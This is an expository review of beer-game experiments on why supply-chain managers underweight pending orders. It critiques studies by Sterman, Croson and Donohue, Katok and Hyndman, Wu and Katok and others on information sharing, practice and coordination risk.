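Sterman fitted the ordering rule from the first section to each player's decisions. The rule uses a fixed target and a running average of incoming orders as expected demand. The supply line includes orders in the mail, beer in the shipping boxes, and anything the supplier owes the player. For each player, a computer searched for the values of α, β, the target and the speed of the running average that brought the rule's orders closest to the actual ones.

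The average β was 0.34 across 40 players. The other four were left out because their estimated α was zero, and the orders of someone who never corrects a gap can't show how they measure it. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the supply line, and 11 counted more than half. For 15 players, β was not significantly different from zero.

Imprecision is a weaker explanation for the insignificant estimates here than in the capital game. Excluding the estimates for the forecast, 26 were insignificant, and 14 of these were exactly zero. The zeros had smaller standard errors on average than the other estimates, so they are unlikely to be just noise.

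The rule explains 71 percent of the variance in a player's orders on average, and less than half for only six players. It also predicts teams' costs reasonably well. When Sterman simulated each team with its own fitted values, the simulated costs explained 40 percent of the variation in the actual costs. The simulated costs were about 5 percent lower because real players changed their orders erratically from week to week.

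The forecasting part of the rule is much less certain. Two thirds of the estimates for the speed of the running average were not statistically significant, because many players' incoming orders varied too little to show how they formed expectations.

Sterman also estimates that players thought they needed a supply line of 8.4 cases, about half of the 16 he calculates as the minimum, and he concludes that they underestimated the delay. The evidence is thin, because the estimate comes from a regression across players that explains only 9 percent of the variation in their targets. The same regression puts the desired stock at 13.9 cases, close to the 12 that everyone started with. That figure is at least plausible, since players had no way to calculate a better target and could easily have aimed to keep the stock they started with.

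A low β doesn't show why a player discounted pending orders. The record sheet had columns for stock and for orders placed, but none for the supply line, so players had to work it out. Some may have doubted that the supplier would deliver. Others may have believed that demand was still rising and that they needed everything they had ordered and more. Researchers later ran versions of the game that rule out some of these explanations. In one, reported in *Behavioral causes of the bullwhip effect*, all players know the distribution of demand.

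The players' habits were also less extreme than the results suggest. The average α was only 0.26. By the stability test from the first section, three of the 44 fitted rules would produce growing swings in a business with steady customers and a prompt supplier. The rest would at worst overshoot and then settle down.

In the game, few players had either of those advantages. Each player's overshoot became the next player's demand, and large orders used up the supplier's stock, which lengthened the lead time just when everyone was ordering most. The 2015 chapter illustrates how little it takes to produce these swings. Sterman prints the results of five games side by side and invites readers to guess which one is a simulation in which all four players use the average fitted values plus a little random noise.

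### Grizzly and Suds

Teams chose their own names, and two factory players show what the supply-line weight does in practice.

The factory player on the Grizzly team had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. Around week 15 the distributor began to order much more, and the factory's stock turned into a backlog. The player ordered about two thirds of the gap between desired and actual stock. Nothing arrived for three weeks, and the player ignored the orders already placed (a β of 0), so they ordered about the same amount again in each of the next two weeks. By the time the first batch was ready, the player had ordered nearly twice the gap.

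The distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, while the factory's rose from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later peaked at 69 cases. By then the distributor also had too much beer and ordered only about 5 cases a week after week 25, so the factory player finished the game with a large stock of unsold beer.

If a manager ignores the supply line and the lead time is three weeks, swings stop fading once α reaches 0.618. Grizzly was just past that limit, so against steady demand the swings would grow by only about 15 percent per cycle. Most of the damage came from the first three weeks of repeated orders, which would have been almost as bad with an α slightly below the limit.

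The Suds factory player had a harder time because the team's distributor orders peaked at 50 cases a week. This player's α was 0.35 and β was 1.05, so the player counted pending orders in full. The factory's orders peaked and began to fall before its backlog reached its maximum, since the player could tell that enough beer was already on the way. The factory's orders rose by only 85 percent as much as the distributor's, while Grizzly's factory orders rose by almost three times as much as its distributor's.

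The two players differed in α as well as β, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of underweighting the supply line. If the Grizzly player had used an α of 0.35 and still ignored pending orders, the first three orders would have totaled 1.05 times the gap instead of 1.95. Counting the supply line as the Suds player did lowers the total to about 0.7. The lower α therefore accounts for much of the difference in those first weeks. Sterman also chose these two games as illustrations, and their incoming orders were very different, so they are not a controlled comparison.

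### What the players blamed

After the game, the leader asks everyone except the retailers to graph their guess of what customers ordered each week. Most draw a large wave, with demand climbing from 4 cases to a peak between 12 and 40, then dropping to between 0 and 12. Factory players and distributors tend to draw the biggest waves, and wholesalers draw smaller ones. Only a few suggest that demand was roughly constant. When the leader turns over the cards, many players are shocked, and some refuse to believe what they show.

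Sterman gives no count of these reactions, so the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure than "most." The players also had some reason to guess that customer demand had caused the swings. A typical factory player saw orders climb to 27 cases a week and then collapse. If the other three players had been ordering sensibly, customer demand would have been the obvious explanation.

Few players pointed out that their team's own decisions had caused the swings, and even fewer mentioned the delays. Sterman calls this an "open-loop" view, in which managers see problems as coming from outside and unaffected by their own actions.

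He argues that this view prevents people from learning. Players who blame customers want better forecasts of customer demand, and many said so when the leader asked how they could improve. But a perfect forecast wouldn't stop someone who ignores pending orders from ordering too much. The benchmark supports this, since its forecast stays at 4 cases for the whole game. Experience could even strengthen the players' view, because they would take every bad season as further proof that customers are fickle.

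This is a plausible account of why the error might persist, but the experiment doesn't test it. The analysis covers one game per team, so it can't show whether a player who blamed the customers would make the same mistakes in a second game.

A simpler exercise suggests that the difficulty doesn't depend on time pressure or teammates. Sterman describes a pencil-and-paper task that he developed with Linda Booth Sweeney. A factory makes 10,000 units a week, orders suddenly rise to 11,000, and production takes four weeks to respond. The firm loses 4,000 units of stock in the meantime, so production must exceed 11,000 a week for long enough to replace them. Of 225 graduate students at MIT, only 44 percent drew production rising above 11,000 a week.

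Students did worse when they had to draw inventory as well as production. Of those who drew both, 23 percent correctly showed production overshooting, compared with 63 percent of those who drew production alone. People corrected too little on paper and too much in the game, but in both cases they had trouble tracking how a stock builds up from its inflows and outflows.

### When the pending orders belong to other people

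In the working paper, Sterman says it is "not credible" that individual managers forget they have goods on order, although the game might suggest that they do. Companies have purchasing records, and managers have more time to consult them than players do between turns.

He suggests looking at markets in which the supply line is divided among many firms. A property developer knows about its own unfinished buildings but may know little about its competitors'. The markets he considers most prone to instability include farm commodities, commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components. Investments in all of these markets take a long time to pay off, and no firm knows everything the others have started.

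Suppose a city is short of 100 offices and has five developers. Every quarter, each developer subtracts its own unfinished projects from the shortage and starts building a tenth of what remains. Each one is careful, with an α of 0.1 and a β of 1. In the first quarter, the five start 50 offices in total. In the second, each subtracts only its own 10, although 50 are on the way. Together they behave like a single manager with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2. With n developers who each respond to the whole shortage, the group's α is n times each member's, and its β is 1/n.

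By the same arithmetic, the group's β would return to 1 if each developer aimed to fill only a fifth of the shortage, even if none of them knew about the others' projects. But a developer who sees high rents has little reason to hold back and an incentive to build before the others do.

The idea is older than the game. In the early 1900s, the French economist Albert Aftalion, whom Sterman quotes in the 2015 chapter, compared the economy to a cold room with a coal fire. Someone who goes by the thermometer keeps adding coal while the room is still cold, and the room becomes unbearably hot once all the coal is burning. Aftalion thought that people learn this quickly at their own hearth, but that entrepreneurs don't, because each looks only at today's profits while all of them are adding coal to the same fire.

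Spreading the supply line over many firms also weakens the common objection that competition should drive bad managers out of business. Each of the five developers accurately counts all of its own projects. The glut hurts all of them, and none can prevent it by managing its own pending orders better.

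## Shared information, shorter delays and training

The players in Sterman's experiment didn't know what customers would buy, couldn't plan with their teammates, and had to work out for themselves how much they had on order. Any of these might help explain a low β. In their 2002 survey, *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management*, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue suggested that managers might underweight the supply line less if companies shared stock and sales data and shortened their delays. Researchers have since tested these remedies in the beer game, along with practice, discussion and better displays.

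Several of the remedies made orders steadier, but not necessarily because players started to count what was on the way. Under the ordering rule, swings also shrink when managers make smaller corrections (a lower α), when goods arrive sooner (a shorter L), and when incoming orders vary less. Researchers can tell whether β has risen only by estimating it from the players' decisions, and they did so in few of these experiments.

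### Seeing everyone's stock

Croson and Donohue ran the main test of shared stock information in *Behavioral causes of the bullwhip effect* (2006; a 2017 paper on stability has the same main title). They told all players that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely, and a note saying so stayed on the board throughout the 48-week game. Under these conditions, someone who follows the order-up-to rule soon just passes on each incoming order, so no stage should amplify the variation in orders.

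Eleven teams of undergraduates, 44 players in all, saw only their own stock. Another 44 players also saw a bar chart of the stock or backlog at all four positions, which the computer updated every week.

| Average variance of orders | Own stock only | Everyone's stock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.73 | 10.13 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.56 | 16.98 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.83 | 23.18 | 52% |
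| Factory | 57.95 | 36.37 | 37% |

Customer demand had a variance of about 7, and without the chart the factories' orders had more than eight times that variance. Amplification therefore occurs even when everyone knows the demand distribution. The chart helped distributors and factories, but the change for retailers and wholesalers was not statistically significant. The distributors' gain may be overstated, because the ratios in Croson and Donohue's text imply a variance of about 39 without the chart, which would make the reduction about 41 percent.

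Very little of this improvement seems to have come from players taking more account of pending orders. Croson and Donohue fitted a separate regression to each player's decisions. Without the chart, players cut their next order by an average of 0.24 cases for every extra case in stock, but by only 0.03 for every extra case on order. In Sterman's rule, these correspond to an α of 0.24 and a β of about 0.13. With the chart, the two weights were 0.19 and 0.03, for a β of about 0.15. Neither weight differed significantly between the groups. All 44 players without the chart gave the supply line less weight than the stock, and so did 42 of the 44 who had it.

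The individual estimates are rough. For 18 of the 44 players without the chart, the supply-line weight has the wrong sign, as if they ordered more because they already had more on order. A player who orders heavily for several weeks in a row has large orders and a large supply line at the same time, and a regression on 46 weeks of data can easily fail to separate the two. *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, which describes a later beer-game experiment, also finds drawbacks in the older ways of estimating players' rules and instead uses multilevel models, which estimate all the players' rules together.

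Gonçalves and Moshtari (2021), in *The impact of information visibility on ordering dynamics in a supply chain*, pooled the 2006 data with data from an experiment on sales data that Croson and Donohue published in 2003. They analysed all the players' decisions together, allowing for lasting differences between individuals. Players with more information, especially those upstream (closer to the factory), reacted less strongly to their own stock and paid more attention to the supply line, and both changes raise β.

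This conflicts with the 2006 conclusion less than it seems to. A pooled analysis can detect a shift that would be hard to see in 88 imprecise individual estimates, so shared information may well raise β a little. But the pooled data also include players who saw sales figures, so the stock chart may not be the only cause. The weaker reaction to stock would also make orders steadier by itself.

The chart wasn't well suited to raising β, because it displayed stock and backlogs but no goods in transit. Croson and Donohue had hoped that players who could see whether their supplier had run out would think about their outstanding orders, but players still had to work out the total on order themselves.

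Croson and Donohue also ran the game without the chart for 20 members of a logistics managers' association. They dropped one team, which had the worst result, because its distributor and factory had colluded. Fifteen of the remaining 16 players underweighted the supply line, and their average weights imply a β of about 0.09, no better than the students'. Yet the variance of orders grew less from one position to the next than it did among the students. These professionals weren't a random sample, and many already knew the game, but they kept orders fairly steady without giving pending orders much weight.

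### Whose stock is worth seeing

If β barely changed, distributors and factories must have used the chart in some other way. Suppose a distributor gets an order for 20 cases, which by itself looks like a surge in demand. If the chart shows 40 unsold cases at the retailer, the distributor can guess that the surge won't last and has less reason to stock up for it.

In *Upstream versus downstream information and its impact on the bullwhip effect*, Croson and Donohue (2005) tested this explanation by showing players upstream and downstream stock separately. They divided 96 MBA students into teams. Players in seven teams saw only their own stock, players in nine also saw the stock of everyone upstream, and players in eight also saw the stock of everyone downstream, towards the customer. The average variance of orders was 80.66 with no extra information, 55.10 when players saw upstream stock and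 30.10 when they saw downstream stock.

The effect of upstream information was not significant. For downstream information, Croson and Donohue report a p-value of 0.044, meaning a 4.4% chance of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect. But their test statistic, z = 1.348, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09 on the one-sided test they used. The evidence is stronger for distributors and factories alone (p = 0.026), the positions where their explanation predicts a gain.

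A supplier probably benefits more from seeing its customers' stock than a customer does from seeing its supplier's. That would help a factory that doesn't want to reveal its own stock, since it could still use the shops' figures. Croson and Donohue measured only orders, so their experiment can't show whether anyone's β changed.

### The replication

The players who saw only their own stock had the same task in the 2005 and 2006 experiments, but the average variance of the MBA students' orders was more than twice that of the undergraduates' orders. That difference is larger than the effect of the chart in 2006, when each condition was a single class. A difference between two classes could therefore look like an effect of information, so a larger replication was needed.

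One replication was done for *Management Science*, which published the 2006 experiment. In *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, Katok and Hyndman repeated the game with 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, while a second team repeated it with 224 at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They tested only the claim that sharing stock information reduces order swings. The 2006 paper reported a p-value of 0.028 for this claim, but Katok and Hyndman report 0.056 for the same test. The lower figure matches a one-sided test, and the higher one misses the usual 5 percent threshold.

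| Variance of players' orders | Original | UT Dallas | Wisconsin-Madison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, own stock only | 32.59 | 8,434 | 1,148 |
| Mean, everyone's stock | 21.67 | 4,347 | 4,647 |
| Median, own stock only | 17.30 | 20.46 | 30.91 |
| Median, everyone's stock | 13.22 | 17.58 | 19.83 |
| p-value | 0.056 | 0.221 | 0.048 |

The mean order variances in the two new samples are implausibly high for a game in which customers buy about 4 cases a week. A few players had variances hundreds or thousands of times higher than anyone's in the original. A single order can produce a variance that high. A player who orders 4 cases every week, except for one order of 1,000, has a variance of about 20,000, which raises the mean of a 112-player group by about 185 and hardly moves the median.

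The medians therefore better show what a typical player did. At Wisconsin, the mean was four times as high with shared information as without it, although the median was more than a third lower. The p-values come from the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the players by variance and compares the ranks, so an outlier counts only as the highest rank, however extreme it is. Katok and Hyndman also tried several ways of removing the outliers and reached the same conclusions.

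The effect was significant at Wisconsin but not at Dallas, and Katok and Hyndman call this a partial replication. The medians fell by 14 percent at Dallas and 36 percent at Wisconsin, compared with 24 percent in the original. This looks more like a modest, hard-to-measure effect than no effect. The Dallas sample was also messier because of the pandemic, with sessions in two different years and some students playing from home.

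Even the Wisconsin result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the test treats the 224 players as independent although they played in 56 teams.

None of this tested supply-line underweighting. The replication didn't estimate how much weight players gave to stock or pending orders. Even if the chart had clearly worked at both universities, players could still have been ignoring the supply line entirely.

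### Shorter lead times and sales data

In the shop that started 12 units short, the manager who ignored the supply line built up a first surplus of 15 units. If the supplier had delivered in two weeks instead of four, the same manager would have ordered only 12 extra units before the first of them arrived. The first surplus would have been 3 units, and the swings would have died out even though β was still 0.

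In *Supply Chain Decision Making*, Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004) used a version of the beer game to confirm that faster order and delivery cycles make a supply chain more efficient. Their study concerns the efficiency of the whole chain, so it supports shorter lead times as a way to reduce the damage but not to improve people's judgement. That distinction may not matter much to a company that mainly wants lower costs, unless the delay is likely to grow again.

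Steckel and colleagues also gave players point-of-sale data, a record of what shoppers buy. Many of Sterman's players had wanted such information, but it didn't always help. When demand kept changing along an S-shaped curve, the data could distract upstream players from their own supply line and the orders from their direct customer, which were more immediately relevant.

Sharing sales data can still help, and Gonçalves and Moshtari cite earlier research in which it reduced the amplification of orders. It lets a factory see real demand early, undistorted by the panic of the players in between. But like a better forecast, it doesn't make players count their pending orders.

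### Pending orders on the screen

The most direct remedy is to calculate and show players the size of their supply line, which Sterman's record sheet left out.

In *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, Wu and Katok (2005) displayed each player's total outstanding orders on the screen in all their games. Demand was random with a known distribution, as in Croson and Donohue's experiments. Among teams with no practice and no discussion, orders still became more variable in 17 of 24 steps from one position to the next. Many players said afterwards they had found the idea of outstanding orders hard to understand. The swings in orders were somewhat smaller than in Croson and Donohue's game, but Wu and Katok had no group without the display, and their students and demand figures were different. Their experiment therefore shows that the display doesn't eliminate the bullwhip effect,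 but not whether it helps.

In *Individual Performance in the Beer Game*, Meyer and Purvanova used an online game that shows cases in transit as stacks on the screen. Teams still spent between $2,500 and $15,000 over 48 weeks, far more than they would have spent by passing on the orders they received. Again, there was no comparison group, and the display left out orders that the supplier had yet to receive or fill.

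Haines and Hodges (2024), in *Decisional Guidance to Promote Motivation in Supply Chain Decision Making*, made the missing comparison between players who are told their supply line and players who must work it out. Students played the wholesaler and the distributor, and software played the retailer and the factory. Every player could see the whole chain on the screen and could calculate their supply line by adding up the right figures. In half the chains, the order form also showed the player's current stock and the number of cases on the way. Players in some chains also saw a column with actual customer demand.

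| Mean total cost per chain | No supply-line figure | Supply-line figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer demand not listed | $56.05 | $33.55 |
| Customer demand listed | $49.19 | $39.34 |

When the order form did not list customer demand, the two extra numbers cut costs by 40 percent (p = 0.0205). Listing demand had no significant effect, and chains that saw both displays did slightly worse on average than those that saw only the supply-line figure. Haines and Hodges suspect that the demand column distracted players. The difference is too small to establish this, but it is consistent with what Steckel and colleagues found.

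The gain is remarkably large, since the players received no information they couldn't have worked out themselves. It seems to have come largely from avoiding very high costs, because the standard deviation of costs fell from $29 to $11. However, each of the two main conditions had only 13 or 14 chains. Haines and Hodges had also excluded six of the original 62 chains because at least one player in each had misunderstood the ordering process. A display that prevents misunderstandings could affect which chains are excluded, which could bias the comparison.

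Haines and Hodges slightly overstate their result when they conclude that they have confirmed underweighting as a cause of poor performance. The order form stated the stock and the supply line together, so either number could have helped, and the paper reports costs rather than estimates of β. Players might, for example, have reacted less to a shortage because they saw it written as a number. The study is still the best evidence that a small change to a screen can help, and a higher β is the most natural explanation. A simple check would be to fit the ordering rule to the same players' decisions.

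### Practice and discussion

Wu and Katok displayed the supply line and also varied how players prepared for the game. Some had no practice, some played 20 practice weeks in the role they would have later, and some practised running the whole chain, walking between four computers to place each position's order. Everyone then had ten minutes to study the instructions and think about strategy, but only half the teams could talk during this time. There were 192 players, with seven to nine teams in each condition.

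| Median standard deviation of orders | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| Practice in one role | 3.72 | 2.30 |
| Practice running the whole chain | 2.77 | 1.75 |

Neither practice nor discussion alone made a significant difference. Among players who had practiced running the whole chain, those who could also talk had significantly steadier orders (one-sided p = 0.047). After practice in one role, the benefit of talking was less certain (p = 0.084). Wu and Katok conclude that practice and discussion work only in combination, because practice helps individuals understand the system and discussion lets them act on that understanding together.

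The players' comments support this account. After running the whole chain, ten of the 32 players who couldn't talk to each other said they had tried to keep their orders steady. Some gave up when a teammate sent a huge order or shipped nothing. This is coordination risk, the uncertainty about whether the others in the chain will order sensibly, and it remains however well a player understands the chain.

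The statistical evidence that discussion helps more after practice is less convincing, because Wu and Katok don't test this directly. They compare discussion with no discussion separately for each kind of practice, and find a significant effect in one case and not in the others. With so few teams, the apparent difference could be chance. A two-sided test would also double the p-value of 0.047 to 0.094, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

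In two experiments, however, Fu and Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon University found that repeated practice significantly improved performance in the beer game. Wu and Katok's players had only one practice run of 20 weeks, which may be too short. It covers less than one of the 21-week cycles in Sterman's games, so a player could finish it before seeing the full result of over-ordering. As with Diehl's players, better scores after practice don't by themselves show that β has risen.

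The same problem affects Wu and Katok's most successful condition. Its median standard deviation of 1.75 is lower than the 2.74 of customer demand, whereas players who follow the order-up-to rule would pass on the full variation in demand. These players must have been following a different plan, probably one that Wu and Katok describe. In it, the retailer keeps enough stock to absorb the ups and downs of demand and orders 4 cases every week, the average customer demand. The other three players run their stock down to zero and then also order 4 cases a week. Three of the seven teams came close to this plan.

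Ordering 4 cases every week is an excellent plan for this game, and a team could hardly carry it out without talking first. It also makes underweighting irrelevant, because the players don't react to their stock or to their supply line. Their α is zero, which leaves no β to estimate. The plan works because average demand is known and never changes. If customers began to buy 8 cases a week, the team would have to start correcting again, and each player would have to remember what was already on the way.

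## Constant demand that everyone knows

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues built a beer game in which customers bought 4 cases every week. Ordering 4 cases a week was the best plan throughout the game, as long as everyone else in the chain did the same. Players were told everything they needed to work this out. They learned what customers would buy before the game, saw it on their screens every week, and all answered quiz questions about it correctly.

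The game began with 4 cases at every step of every delay and no stock. Because demand never changes, the ideal stock level is zero. If all four players pass on the order they receive, nobody holds stock or owes beer, and the team has no costs over the 48 weeks. Unlike Sterman's players, who had to adjust to a rise in demand, these players only had to keep ordering the same amount.

The 160 players, nearly all undergraduates, came from a large public university in the northeastern United States. Croson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 players to each of four versions of the game. Players earned $5 for showing up and up to $20 more, depending on their team's costs.

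### Four versions of one game

In the baseline, ten teams of four played with no further help. Another ten teams also heard the best rule explained before they started, an order-up-to rule with a target of 16 cases for stock and outstanding orders together (12 for the factory). The explanation was public, so each player knew the others had heard it too.

In the automated version, 40 people heard the same rule, but each played with three computer programs and knew that the programs followed it. Ten people took each position. The last ten teams played the baseline game without hearing the rule, but every player started with 12 cases in stock.

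| | Baseline | Rule announced | Partners automated | 12 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of orders | 15.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 (human player) | 3.8 |
| The same, retailers only | 3.9 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Median team cost | $9,151 | $3,396 | – | $1,890 |
| Median cost of one player | $336 (retailer) | $122 (retailer) | $47 (human player) | – |
| Steps at which variability rose | 79% | 83% | – | 62% |
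| Median α | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Median β | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Median width of 95% interval for β | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

No baseline team stayed close to 4 cases a week. In the eight teams that Croson and colleagues analysed, the factories ordered an average of 19 cases a week, or about 900 per factory over the game, while each team's customers bought 192. The factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500 in a single week.

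Orders became more variable at 19 of the 24 steps from one position to the next, where chance alone would give about 12 (p = 0.0025). This is strong evidence that people can create a bullwhip effect even when customer demand is constant and nobody has to forecast it.

Hearing the rule cut the standard deviation of orders by about two thirds (p = 0.012). Swings in orders still grew at 83 percent of the steps along the chain. Median team cost also fell, but the evidence for this was weaker (p between 0.05 and 0.10).

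Starting with extra stock helped at least as much, even though those players were never told the rule. Their median team cost was $1,890, of which storing 12 cases at each position for 48 weeks would have accounted for $1,152. Orders still tended to become more variable towards the factory, but this was only marginally significant (p = 0.097).

### The teams that ordered thousands of cases

These figures leave out some of the players. Croson and colleagues flagged anyone whose order variance was more than 2.29 standard deviations above the average for their position and version of the game. They dropped a team of four if at least two of its members were flagged. This removed two baseline teams, three teams with extra stock, and none of the teams that had heard the rule. They also removed four or five people with automated partners (the paper's counts differ).

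In one excluded baseline team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, yet the wholesaler once ordered 30,000 and the distributor 20,000. Including the excluded teams raises the average baseline cost from $10,771 to $202,646.

Croson and colleagues argue that dropping outliers makes their tests tougher, because it shrinks the differences between versions. That is right for the announced rule, since only the baseline loses its worst teams. The argument is less convincing for the extra stock, where they drop three of ten teams. With every team included, the p-value rises from 0.0065 to 0.09 for the cost saving and from 0.001 to 0.032 for steadier orders. The median cost is still far lower with the extra stock ($2,840 against $13,105), so the extra stock probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the main results suggest.

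### Coordination risk

In a questionnaire after the game, several players wrote that they had realised ordering 4 cases a week would be cheapest, but didn't believe their teammates understood this or would act on it. One retailer tried to keep 4 cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line". A distributor thought that ordering 10 would leave enough to cover a large incoming order. A factory player tried to guess what the others would do, and watched their orders jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4.

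Croson and colleagues see this as coordination risk, which Wu and Katok's players also faced. A player may suspect that the others don't know the best rule, or know it but won't follow it. Announcing the rule addresses the first worry, but only automating the other players addresses both.

The worry is reasonable because a case of backlog costs twice as much as a case in stock, and a player with an empty shelf goes into backlog as soon as an order for more than 4 cases comes in. Ordering 4 cases every week is best if the whole team does it, but a player with erratic teammates may do better by ordering differently. *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2017) studies this problem by training an AI system to play one position well with teammates who may not play well.

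But a player can build a buffer only by ordering more, and the supplier has no spare stock either. Suppose a retailer wants 4 spare cases, orders 8 in week 1, and then goes back to ordering 4. The larger order reaches the wholesaler in week 3. The wholesaler has only 4 cases to ship, owes the other 4, and orders 4 extra. The distributor falls short in the same way in week 5, and the factory in week 7. The factory finishes the extra beer in week 10, and the retailer receives it in week 16.

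In this example, everyone orders perfectly after the first week, but the retailer still waits 15 weeks for a delivery that should take four, and the three suppliers incur $84 in backlog costs. A retailer who also ignored pending orders would see an empty shelf throughout and keep ordering extra. So wanting a buffer can start a shortage, and underweighting the supply line can turn it into large swings.

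If everyone starts with 12 cases, the wholesaler ships all 8 at once. The retailer has the spare cases in week 5, and nobody goes into backlog. Croson and colleagues call this reserve coordination stock. Unlike ordinary safety stock, which protects against changes in demand or deliveries from outside the chain, it protects against the unpredictable decisions of the people in the chain. It doesn't make those people more predictable, and it may cost more than it saves when goods spoil quickly or are made for one customer.

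Croson and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Su that coordination risk can produce a bullwhip effect even when suppliers fill every order immediately, provided that people make some errors in their decisions. Underweighting can't be the cause in that case, because there is no supply line to underweight.

### When the partners are computers

If players ignored pending orders only because they didn't trust their partners, β should have risen to about 1 once the partners were reliable programs. The median was 0.14, not significantly different from the baseline's 0.08 (p = 0.27). Ninety-six percent of the individual estimates were significantly below 1.

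The players' orders did become steadier. A player with automated partners always receives orders for exactly 4 cases, so the fair comparison is with retailers in the other versions, who also had a steady customer. The median standard deviation of orders was 1.7 for players with automated partners and 3.9 for baseline retailers (p = 0.012). Retailers who had heard the rule but had human partners had a median of 2.5, and the difference from 1.7 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Most of the improvement may therefore have come from hearing the rule.

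Nine of the 40 players with automated partners ordered 4 cases every week. None of the 100 analysed players with human partners did. This is consistent with coordination risk, but sticking to 4 is also much easier when no teammate suddenly asks for 200.

The players' first moves are harder to explain as hedging. Croson and colleagues counted the players who ordered something other than 4 cases before anything had changed in their incoming orders, deliveries or stock. In the baseline, 72 percent did so, compared with 75 percent when players had heard the rule and 69 percent when their partners were automated. On average, these players ordered 2.6 cases too many in the baseline, 6.3 after hearing the rule, and 3.9 with automated partners.

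A player with three automated partners had nothing to guard against. Some players may have distrusted the software anyway, or grown bored with typing 4. Others may have misapplied the rule. A player who heard "bring the total to 16", saw an empty shelf and forgot the 12 cases already on order would have ordered 16 instead of 4. Croson and colleagues speculate that supply chains trigger an unconscious fear of other people's mistakes even when no other people are involved, but they can't test this with their data.

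The questionnaire answers therefore explain only part of what happened. People may sincerely say they ordered extra because of their teammates, but they might have done so even without teammates.

α seems to be the weight that changed. Its median was 0.47 in the baseline and between 0.24 and 0.28 in the other versions. None of these drops is significant at the 5 percent level (the p-values range from about 0.07 to 0.12), but α was lower in every other version, and by enough to matter. According to the equation in the first section, with β at 0.08 and a lead time of four weeks, swings stop fading once α reaches about 0.50, just above the baseline median.

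Croson and colleagues simulated a team in which all four players used the median baseline values. The factory's orders first peaked at 16 cases, and the team spent $1,650. Lowering only α, to 0.28, reduced the peak to 10 cases and the cost to $1,332. The change is in the right direction, but the real baseline teams spent a median of $9,151, far more than the simulated team, presumably because one extreme player can greatly raise the costs of a team with three moderate ones.

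They explain the lower α by comparing the players to drivers. A driver who follows too closely has to brake hard whenever the car ahead slows, while one who leaves a gap can ease off the gas. Similarly, players with some stock, or with partners they trust, may feel less need to react strongly to a shortage.

### Neglect, hedging or a bad estimate

A median β of 0.08 could mean that players overlooked what they had on order, that they discounted it on purpose, or that the estimates are wrong.

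Deliberate hedging should mostly show up in the target, because a player who wants a buffer can aim higher and still count every pending order. Suppliers in this game eventually deliver every case, even if late, so players have no reason to treat an order as if most of it will never come. The baseline players' median target for stock and counted supply line together was 4.42 cases, while the right figure for everyone but the factory was 16. If players wanted 16 cases on order and gave them a weight of 0.08, their desired stock was about 3 cases. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different players, but it is about the size of the buffer that the cautious retailer described.

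A player who knows they tend to lose track of pending orders could compensate by making smaller corrections, and a low β might then be a sensible way to save effort. Croson and colleagues tested this for the teams that started with extra stock. They used simulation to find the α that minimized costs for each β, and this α falls sharply as β falls. The players' own values didn't follow that pattern. The correlation between α and β was 0.25 (p = 0.21), and practically zero with outliers included. In the other three versions combined, it was 0.16 (p = 0.12).

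So there's no good evidence that players who ignored the supply line knew to be careful. But the test isn't very powerful. With 27 players, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.6, and errors in the individual estimates would make any real relationship look weaker.

Those errors are large. The 95 percent interval around a player's β, which can range only from 0 to 1, was typically 0.29 wide in the baseline and 0.50 wide with automated partners. That is usually precise enough to show that a player didn't count the whole supply line, as it did for 80 percent of the baseline players, but not to distinguish a player who ignored pending orders from one who counted a quarter of them. In the baseline, 60 percent of the estimates were not significantly different from zero.

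The method also pushes some estimates down. Croson and colleagues restricted β to values between 0 and 1, so the estimate for someone who counts their whole supply line can only err downward. Orders that never deviate from 4 contain no information about β, so the median of 0.14 excludes the nine best players with automated partners. If those players understood their supply lines, the median is too low for the group as a whole. The rule also fits the remaining players in that version poorly, explaining less than a third of the variation in a typical player's orders (median R² of 0.29).

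None of this can raise a typical β of about 0.1 to 1. In *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman fitted the same rule to 240 players who knew that demand was constant, and found a median β of 0.16. β was significantly below 1 for 83 percent of them. The median in Sterman's original game was 0.30.

Announcing a rule to count pending orders barely changed β, so not realising that they should count them probably explains little of the players' underweighting. The results also don't support the idea that a lighter mental load raises β. If players understood the rule but were too busy guessing at their teammates' plans to apply it, β should have been lowest in the baseline and with extra stock, where they had the most to work out, and highest with automated partners. Instead, players with extra stock had the highest median, 0.24. None of the differences from the baseline is significant, so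 the ranking may be chance.

*An Alternative Theoretical Explanation and Empirical Insights into Overordering Behavior* (2011) disputes the theory that people cannot recognise what is in the pipeline. It proposes a "correction model" of why people overreact, based on a company case study and laboratory experiments. The objection is fair against the strongest version of the theory, since a player could be aware of pending orders and still give them little weight.

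### Hoarding and phantom orders

The standard rule assumes that players keep the same target throughout. A player who panics when deliveries are late may raise the target, which a fixed-target model can't represent. The player would then place large orders while the supply line was already large, which could look like neglect of the supply line.

Dogan and Sterman therefore tried a rule in which the number of cases a player wants on order depends on how slow the supplier seems. In one version, players estimate the delay by dividing the cases on order by the cases that arrive each week. Suppose a player wants 6 cases a week to rebuild stock, but the supplier can ship only 4. With 16 cases on order, the delay looks like four weeks, so the player wants 24 on order. With 24 on order and still only 4 arriving each week, the delay looks like six weeks, so the player wants 36, and the next target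 after that is 54.

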